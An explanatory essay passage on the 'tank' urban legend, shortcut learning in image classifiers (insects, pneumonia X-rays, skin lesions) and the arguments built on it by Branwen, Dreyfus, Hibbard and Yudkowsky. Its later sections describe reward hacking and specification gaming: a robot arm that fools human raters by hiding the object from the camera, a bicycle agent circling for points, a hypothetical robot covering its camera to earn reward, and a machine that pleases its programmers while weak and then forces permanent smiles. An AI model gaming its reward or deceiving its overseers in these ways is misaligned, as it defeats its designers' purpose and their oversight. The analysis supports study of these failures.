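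The researchers took several pictures of each insect. For their published tests, they kept all the pictures of one insect on the same side of the split, so that a classifier could not score well by remembering individuals. This common precaution would not have stopped a classifier from relying on the bubbles, because a new insect of the same class would usually have come out of the same box on the same day, with the same bubbles in its pictures.

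Someone in the group found the insect classifier's mistake before anyone relied on it, by looking at a map of what it was using. Dietterich knew the tank story when he wrote his account, since he wrote that he had made "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)". If he already knew the story when the photography began, knowing it did not prevent the mistake.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

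Many reports of this kind come from medicine. Dan Piponi said in 2017 that a network at his work had used the annotations on X-rays to identify the hospital, which was a clue to the injury because hospitals specialise in different injuries. In the best-measured case, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a network on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested it on X-rays from Indiana University.

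They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random picture with pneumonia than to a random picture without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. The network got 0.931 on held-out pictures from the two hospitals it had trained on and 0.815 on the Indiana pictures.

The likely reason is that the two sources differed greatly in how many patients had pneumonia. About 34.2% of the 42,396 Mount Sinai pictures showed it, but only 1.2% of the 112,120 from the NIH. Consider a rule that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai picture a high score and every NIH picture a low one. Mount Sinai supplied about 14,500 of the 15,800 pictures with pneumonia, or 91.5%, and about 27,900 of the 138,700 without it, or 20.1%. When two pictures come from the same hospital the rule cannot rank them, which counts as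 half a success, so

AUC = ½ × (1 + 0.915 − 0.201) ≈ 0.857

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test pictures. They also trained a network to identify the hospital, which it did correctly more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right, which looked different from one hospital to another.

The Indiana pictures all came from one place, so the network could not use the hospital as a clue. It still scored 0.815, so it must have learned something about pneumonia as well. In real cases, networks often learn a shortcut alongside real knowledge, and their performance drops without falling to chance. Such a drop is harder to notice than the one in the tank story because the network still works fairly well.

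Whether a clue is an accident also depends on where people will use the network. Branwen discusses skin-cancer classifiers that gave a higher probability of cancer when the photograph showed a ruler or purple ink on the skin. Dermatologists measure and mark the spots that worry them, so the ruler and the ink are useful clues as long as dermatologists keep doing this. But a patient who photographs a mole at home without a ruler could get a falsely reassuring answer.

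### Would a modern network learn the brightness?

Branwen asked this question in 2017 about convolutional networks, which pass small filters across a picture and were then the standard design for image recognition. Branwen concluded that a network could still learn to rely on brightness alone, but that this was much less likely than in the 1960s. Several of Branwen's reasons hold up less well than others against the cases above.

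**Normalised inputs.** Programmers usually standardise pictures before a network receives them. Whether this removes differences in overall brightness, as Branwen argues it tends to, depends on the method. The common method subtracts one fixed number from every picture and divides by another, both calculated from the whole training set. In the invented example with averages of 90 and 150, subtracting 120 and dividing by 60 gives −0.5 for the cloudy pictures and +0.5 for the sunny ones, so the network can use the gap as easily as before. CLIP's standard preparation uses this method, with one pair of numbers for each colour.

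Only standardising each picture by its own average and spread removes the gap, because every picture then has an average of zero. Shadows and clouds remain either way, as they did after Philco's Laplacian.

**Altered training copies.** Programmers also train on copies of each picture that they have shifted, cropped, flipped, brightened or darkened. Branwen is right that this makes brightness a worse clue, but the size of the changes matters. Suppose that the program adds a random amount between −b and +b to the brightness of each picture. If b is less than 30, the cut-off at 120 still separates averages of 90 and 150 perfectly, leaving aside the spread within each group. For larger values the share of pictures that brightness alone gets right is

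(b + 30) / 2b

With b at 60 this is 75%, and with b at 100 it is 65%. A network that can also see the tank would then do better to use it. But a well-hidden tank may be a weaker clue than brightness, even at 65%, and the network would still use brightness as well. The method also works only for changes a programmer thought of. Nobody would have added random bubbles to pictures of insects before finding out about the bubbles.

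The first layers of a convolutional network are small filters that mostly learn to respond to edges and simple patterns. According to Branwen, this makes such networks favour shapes over averages. The Aligned AI reconstruction doesn't contradict this, because its version of CLIP was a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into squares and has less of a built-in preference for edges. The wolf classifier contradicts it to some extent, since it used the output of a convolutional network's early layers and learned about snow. Edge filters help a network ignore differences in total light, but they can still respond to bubbles, which have edges.

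Branwen puts the most weight on the argument about pre-training on varied pictures. Few people now train a network from scratch on a few hundred photographs. Most fine-tune one that has already learned from a million or more, taken by many people in many places. A shortcut that works for one class rarely works across a thousand. A pre-trained network should also recognise tanks already.

The Army itself has run a similar test. In *Developing Scene Understanding Neural Software for Realistic Autonomous Outdoor Missions*, a 2017 report from the US Army Research Laboratory, Tunick and Meyers trained a convolutional network on 1.2 million general photographs in 1,000 classes, which took 32 days on a notebook computer. They then tested it on pictures of Army tanks under clear and cloudy skies, in a dust storm, in rain and in snow. The network classified a tank in a sandstorm correctly and with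 high confidence, but they complained that it gave no information about the storm. This is the reverse of the tank story, in which the network learned the weather instead of the tanks. They also found that small differences in brightness, blur or cropping could change the five most likely labels, and they tested too few pictures to show how often the network would fail.

Pre-training gives much less protection when people fine-tune the network on a badly collected set, which Tunick and Meyers didn't do. The classifier in the Aligned AI post started from CLIP, the wolf classifier from Inception, and Zech and colleagues' from a network pre-trained on the same sort of general photographs. Branwen's list of real cases includes another, from a 2017 competition to identify fish in photographs taken on fishing boats. Gidi Shperber found that a pre-trained VGG network solved the training pictures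 almost immediately and then failed on the competition's separate test pictures. Each boat caught mostly certain species, so the network could predict the fish from the boat.

Pre-training gives a network features for tanks, but also for snow, boats and daylight. Fine-tuning sets how much each feature counts based only on the new labels, which may correlate with daylight as closely as with tanks.

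Newer and much larger models still have the problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on 1,364 multiple-choice questions covering 124 kinds of misleading clue. No researcher had fine-tuned these models on a biased set, so the clues came from their general training. The best model got 37.1% right. That score does not indicate how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use, because the researchers built the test from questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had got wrong. Stronger models have also replaced the ones tested, which dated from early 2025. After extra training on artificial examples of misleading clues, accuracy rose to 78.4% on kinds of clue that the training had left out, which suggests that much of the weakness can be fixed once somebody has found it. Finding it is still harder, and most of the correction methods in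 the 2026 reproducibility study can be used only after somebody has done so.

**Heat maps and other checks.** The evidence from these checks mostly supports Branwen. Dietterich's group found the bubbles with a saliency map, and 25 of Ribeiro's 27 students pointed to the snow after seeing the explanations. A heat map of a network that relied on brightness would not highlight the tank, which would make anyone looking at it suspicious.

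However, one of the checks that Branwen recommends would fail on a fine-tuned network. Programmers can display the filters in a network's lower layers, and Branwen expects those of a brightness detector to look like random noise. That would be true if the network had been trained from scratch, but a fine-tuned network's lower filters come from its earlier training. As Branwen notes, programmers often keep them fixed, so they would look normal whatever the upper layers had learned. Heat maps can also mislead when the accidental feature is on the object or right beside it. If every tank in the pictures had stood in fresh tracks, a map that highlighted the area around the treads would have seemed to show that the network had learned to recognize tanks.

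**Asking where the tank is.** A military user would normally want a network to mark the tank's position as well as report that there is one. A brightness detector would fail at this during training, as it would have in Null and Lobur's version. Training a network to locate tanks takes more work, since somebody has to outline the tank in each training picture. The method also doesn't suit every task. The pneumonia network, for example, only had to give a probability for the whole X-ray.

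Branwen's narrow claim is therefore reasonable. A competent team today would probably not hand over a network that measured only the total light, because one of these checks would expose it. The wider claim, that such failures are not particularly common or serious, is harder to judge. Branwen supports it with tests of classifiers across public collections of photographs. Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros showed in 2011 that a car classifier trained on one well-known collection fell from 57% to 36% when tested on another. None of their classifiers dropped to near zero, and Branwen cites later studies of convolutional networks in which the loss was smaller. But those collections contain pictures from thousands of photographers, whereas the tank photographs, the insects and the hospital X-rays each came from one or two sources. The drop is likely to be larger in such cases.

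Branwen adds that if the problem were common, people would have many real examples and would not need to repeat a fictional one. There are more examples now than in 2017, and the insect project is an example of why many more may go unreported. The Oregon project's web page lists more than twenty publications, none with bubbles in the title. The group was at a public university and had no secrets to protect, yet its mistake seems to be known mainly because Dietterich was willing to talk about it.

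That slightly weakens the argument from the missing report, but the report is still missing. The experiments show that a network trained on badly matched photographs can learn the weather, which would be true even if no one in the Army had ever photographed a tank for the purpose. Dietterich can say whose insects they were, how the students photographed them and how the group found the mistake, but nobody has been able to give a similar account of the Army's network.

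## What the story has been used to argue

People usually tell the tank story to support an argument, but not every argument needs the Army to have actually made the mistake. An invented example is enough to show that a network could learn the wrong lesson from its training pictures, but it cannot show how often this happens or how hard the mistake is to find.

### What a network would have to share with people

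Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, used the story to argue that a network must share the brain's "size, architecture, initial connections, configuration and socialization" if it is to generalise as people do. Everyone who builds networks agrees that an intelligent one should treat new inputs of the same type in the same way, but the training examples don't determine what counts as the same type. The brothers compared this to intelligence-test questions that ask for the next item in a sequence, which always have more than one possible answer. People mostly agree on one because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable. When a network's answer surprises its designer, one could equally well say that it failed to generalise or that it was using a different definition of the type all along.

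Dreyfus and Dreyfus made the argument before they used the tank story. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988) presents it in many of the same sentences, with no mention of tanks in the passage, and begins the conclusion with "Perhaps". Their 1992 version drops the "Perhaps" and tells the tank story just before the conclusion. The story made the argument more vivid, and may have made them more confident in it, but it added no new premise. In his own 1992 book, Hubert Dreyfus draws a milder lesson from the story, that a network must share our commonsense understanding of the world.

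The 1988 article also addresses the obvious objection that a designer can restrict a network to a family of sensible rules, such as those whose answer stays the same when the whole picture gets brighter. With enough examples, only one rule in the family will fit. The brothers replied that such a network has only the intelligence its designer built in for one context, and lacks the common sense to adapt to another. That is a fair point about general intelligence, but the Army in the story wanted a tank detector, and such a restriction would have worked well for that.

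Networks may generalise differently from us, but that is a weak reason to think they must be built like us. In the story, photographing the tanks and the empty woods in the same mixture of weather would have fixed the fault without making the network any more like a brain. Animals with brains can also make this kind of mistake. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* mentions dogs that the Soviet army trained to attack tanks in the Second World War. The dogs had trained on Soviet tanks and attacked those instead of German ones, apparently because they recognised the fuel.

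People may also learn the wrong cue. N. Katherine Hayles followed her version of the tank story with one about American gunners in the Gulf War, whose simulators had shown flames shooting out of destroyed tanks. Investigators found that the gunners had fired four or five times as much ammunition as they needed at some Iraqi tanks, and guessed that the gunners had been waiting for flames. Hayles warns that this story, too, may be apocryphal.

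The brothers' 1992 article contains a better argument, which doesn't involve tanks. A network has so many adjustable weights that even tens of thousands of correct answers don't determine them. Two networks that start from different weights can agree on every training case and disagree completely on new ones. The brothers added that the success stories at the time came from training many networks and publicising the one that did best on extra test cases. They proposed copying how people are taught. Chess beginners learn explicit rules before they gain experience, which may be why experts who have seen different games still tend to agree. Anyone can test the claim about differing networks by training several, whether or not the tank story is true.

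Dennis Polis used the story in *God, Science and Mind* to argue that training a network is "mindless" because the system has no idea what the exercise is for. His argument does not depend on the network's failure, since a network that had learned to recognise tanks perfectly would not have known this either.

### Looking inside a trained network

Fraser concluded from the story that any automatically trained network with more than a few dozen neurons is "virtually impossible to analyze and understand", so nobody can tell whether it has memorised its inputs or is cheating in some other way. He gave the example of networks that predict the stock market. Their first results were extremely good, but investors hesitated to trust their money to something nobody understood.

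This is a claim about what people can find out, and an invented story cannot support it. Fraser's plot even counts against it. Without having to understand the network, the scientists use the photographs from the vault to rule out memorisation, and the Pentagon uses new photographs to discover that the network can't find tanks.

They could also have tested whether the network was relying on the weather. In the invented example from the first section, cloudy pictures have an average brightness of about 90 and the network answers "tank" below 120. If someone adds 60 to the brightness of every point in a cloudy tank picture, the answer changes to "no tank" while the tank is still there. This test works for a network of any size.

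Part of Fraser's claim survives, because a test can only check for something that somebody has thought of. It is easy to find out whether a network uses brightness once a person suspects that it does. The harder complaint today is that people don't know how a system will generalise to situations nobody has tried, which is the problem Yudkowsky had emphasised. According to *A brief(ish) introduction to LM psychology* (2026), the builders of language models know exactly which computations a model performs and can run it on any input, but still can't tell whether it has taken on their values or is going to hurt people.

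### From tanks to goals

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make advanced AI safe. Simple machines would first learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their values. In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligent machine built this way might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces, and he used the tank story to explain why.

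Hibbard treated the tank story as fact. He called the Army's "primitive neural network experiments" a failure of intelligence that more capable machines would not repeat. Hibbard (2006) added in *Reply to AIRisk* that the smiley-face scenario contradicts itself, since it needs a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny drawing from a human face.

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several mailing lists, answered that a program can easily tell two pictures apart by comparing them point by point. The difficulty is deciding which pictures belong together, and nothing in a picture settles that. He argued that a network the size of a planet would have failed in the same way on the same photographs. He also imagined researchers who wanted a weather detector, used the same pictures and labels with a slightly different learning method, and were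 dismayed to find that the network had learned to detect tanks, in which case the tank detector would look like the stupid network.

The reversed case is openly invented, but it makes the point better than the original, which Hibbard could dismiss as a primitive Army experiment. The reversed case does not depend on how good the machine is. The labels fit both concepts equally well, and one is the right answer because of what the researchers wanted, which was not in the data.

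Hibbard (2006), replying under the same title, argued that people agree on most classes closely enough to understand each other, and agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley face is not a human being. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. The dispute is about that condition, because the machine would also have to learn from examples what agreement is. Yudkowsky had already imagined it building tiny loudspeakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

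In *Magical Categories*, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a machine that trains on eleven labelled pictures, three of smiles and eight of frowns, cats, boats and cars. It must then classify eleven new things, including one human smile and two molecular smiley faces. There are 2¹¹, or 2,048, ways to sort these into smiles and non-smiles, and if the machine may use any rule at all, the training labels exclude none of them.

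Counting possibilities in this way shows that examples alone don't determine the concept, but not that a learner will probably end up with the wrong one. A child learning what a smile is also faces an enormous number of rules that fit the examples, and children still learn it. The outcome depends on inductive bias, the learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the examples equally well. Yudkowsky makes the same point himself.

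He also overstates how fragile a learned rule is. He writes that if the training problems and the real ones have "the slightest difference in context", past success gives no statistical guarantee of future success. The ordinary guarantee does lapse, but a weaker one remains. Let d be the share of the field pictures that one would have to replace to give them the same mixture as the researchers' pictures. As long as the correct label for a given picture stays the same, then

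accuracy in the field ≥ accuracy on the researchers' kind of picture − d

In the story, the researchers had only pictures of tanks under cloud and woods in sun. If weather and tanks are independent in the Pentagon's pictures, half of them show tanks in sun or woods under cloud, so d, the share of unfamiliar kinds of pictures, is 50%. Accuracy can then fall from 100% to 50% at worst, the result the Pentagon complained about. If only 2% of its pictures had been of unfamiliar kinds, the network could have lost at most two percentage points. But nobody knows d before looking at pictures from the field.

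The bound is little reassurance when the learned concept is a goal, because a machine that pursues a goal helps create the cases it encounters. Suppose a robot received a reward every time the tank network answered "tank". It could get the reward by putting a dark filter over the camera. A more capable robot would find the filter sooner, and nearly all the pictures would then be of a kind that was rare or absent in training. Yudkowsky's smiley faces are cases of this sort, and they matter because a powerful machine would have a reason to make them.

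Some borderline cases pose a problem that the tank story does not. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, the American woman whose relatives fought in court over whether doctors should stop keeping her alive. A machine could not learn what to do about her from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece, because nobody then was on life support with a badly damaged brain. The people labelling those pictures would have had no view on the question. Anyone could have labelled a tank in sunshine correctly, so the photographs missing in the tank story were easy to supply.

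Language models have since weakened the smiley-face example. They have learned from an enormous amount of human writing and can answer correctly when asked whether a molecular smiley face is a person smiling. Hibbard was right that a capable machine can pick up the human consensus. But the 2008 essay has a second step. Yudkowsky supposes that Hibbard does teach a machine exactly which expressions people call smiles. The machine pleases its programmers while it is weak, and once it is powerful enough, it fixes human faces into permanent smiles. In this case the machine understands the concept perfectly, and the fault is in its goal. The tank story has no parallel to this because the network's only task was to sort photographs. People were still linking to the essay in LessWrong discussions in early 2025, including one about whether this kind of argument had held up.

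### Biased photographs or a badly stated objective

Researchers call it specification gaming when a system meets its stated objective in a way that defeats its designers' purpose. The tank network seems to be an example. The researchers asked it to separate two groups of photographs, and Fraser wrote that it had picked the most obvious way of doing so. A commenter on *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, a 2011 post on LessWrong, described a dog that did something similar. The owner sat on the floor to teach the dog to roll over, then later gave the command from a chair. The dog shuffled to the right, hit the wall and fell over. The commenter thought the dog had done exactly what he was taught, which was to keep his head pointed at his owner and shuffle right until he flipped.

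In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen argues that biased data and a wrong objective are different problems. More representative photographs would fix the tank network, but no amount of data fixes a wrong objective, and a better learning method makes that problem worse because it finds loopholes in the objective more reliably.

One of Branwen's examples is a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a program for steering a simulated bicycle closer to a target but didn't penalise it for moving away. The program learned to ride in circles. Suppose the target is 1,000 metres away and each metre gained earns a point. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. A loop that gains ten metres and then loses them earns ten points a lap, so after 101 laps circling has earned more, and further practice reinforces it.

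The two cases differ in how the intended behaviour scores. A network that recognised tanks would have got all 200 photographs right, the same as the weather detector, and it would have scored higher if the photographs had been taken in mixed weather. On the bicycle, the intended behaviour scores lower than the unintended one. By this test the tank story is not specification gaming, although the distinction is less clear if some of the tanks were hidden so well that even a good recogniser would have missed them. In that case the weather detector would have scored higher, and training would have favoured it.

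The tank project would also have had a wrong objective of the kind Branwen worries about, and none of the usual versions mentions it. Ordinary training counts every mistake the same, but the researchers who tried the CONFLEX method on aerial photographs considered a missed target worse than a false alarm. A network that estimates the probability of a tank should report one whenever that probability exceeds

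cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a tank is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the network should report a tank once the probability of one reaches 10%. Counting both mistakes equally raises that threshold to 50%, and perfectly balanced photographs would not correct this error.

Branwen's distinction between biased data and a wrong objective is harder to maintain when a system learns its objective from examples. One case on Branwen's list comes from a 2017 experiment in which people judged the movements of a simulated robot arm, and a second network learned to predict their judgements and supplied the reward. The arm learned to stop between the camera and the object, where it only looked as if it had reached the goal. The objective was wrong because it rewarded looking right, and the data were biased because everyone had seen the arm from one side.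 A second camera would have shown that the arm had not reached the goal. Hibbard's proposal also combines the two problems. Yudkowsky can therefore use the tank story as an analogy for learned goals even though the original network had no goal.

Branwen also calls dataset bias self-limiting, because a system's mistakes in use give its builders new examples to train on. This is true only if someone later finds out the right answer, and an army that misses a camouflaged tank may never learn that it was in the picture.

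### Whether to go on telling it

Branwen thinks people should stop telling the story, even as a useful fiction. Branwen argues that discussions of AI risk already rely too much on fiction, with the *Terminator* films as the worst offender, and that a legend doesn't show how common or serious dataset bias is. The story also makes neural networks look like toys whose failures are funny and easy to explain once someone compares the photographs. Branwen considers adversarial examples more typical of modern networks. These are inputs deliberately altered so that an otherwise flawless network gets them wrong, and people find them very hard to explain.

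Finally, Branwen argues that the story is no use to researchers, who need real failures to test their diagnostic tools on. This is the least convincing of the objections, because a made-up failure can serve as the design for a real test. Leask and colleagues called the story apocryphal but recreated the failure to test their remedy. Ribeiro and colleagues also had to make their wolf classifier bad on purpose. Henderson and Rothe used the story to explain what their program was for.

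The objection about frequency is stronger. A listener who hears only about the tanks might conclude that the fault is everywhere or that it disappeared with the perceptron. The hospital X-rays and Dietterich's insects are better examples here because what happened in them is known. Real cases can get garbled too, as the wolves did within about a year, but a doubtful reader can check the paper and correct the error.

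People who defend the story say that an example can be invented as long as the teller admits it. Fraser wrote that his version might be apocryphal but that "it doesn't really matter". David Gerhard called it probably apocryphal and said that it "describes a true difficulty with neural nets". Blay Whitby introduced it as an urban myth that might make his point clearer. They are right that an invented example can show how a shortcut passes a held-out test, because a reader can follow the reasoning without trusting anyone's report.

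An obviously fictional example would do this more safely. In a Hacker News discussion of *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, one reader said they had first met the idea in a science-fiction novel, probably by Peter Watts. In it, a network that controls a subway station's ventilation is supposed to respond to the crowds, but it responds to the hands of a clock instead, because the crowds keep to a timetable. The example shows how such a network can seem to work properly, and no reader would mistake it for a real event.

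The tank story is riskier because it sounds like history, and the warning that it may not be true is the first thing tellers drop. Six of the thirteen versions compared in the section on published tellings express no doubt, and Dreyfus's book omits the word "legend", which his article uses. Even if four out of five tellers kept the warning, it would survive five retellings in a row only about a third of the time, since 0.8⁵ is about 0.33.

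Quotation can also drop caveats about the story. Yudkowsky's finished book chapter has a footnote saying that the story may be apocryphal and that he found no first-hand report. The 2011 LessWrong post calls the story a parable but quotes the passage without the footnote, so the quotation itself reads as fact.

The AI Incident Database still includes a warning that the incident may not have happened, but only in the description of Incident 29. The fields below the description are inconsistent. One lists the government as the harmed party, and another indicates that no identifiable party suffered harm. None of the fields can record doubt about whether an incident happened, so anyone who counts incidents by those fields will count this one as real.
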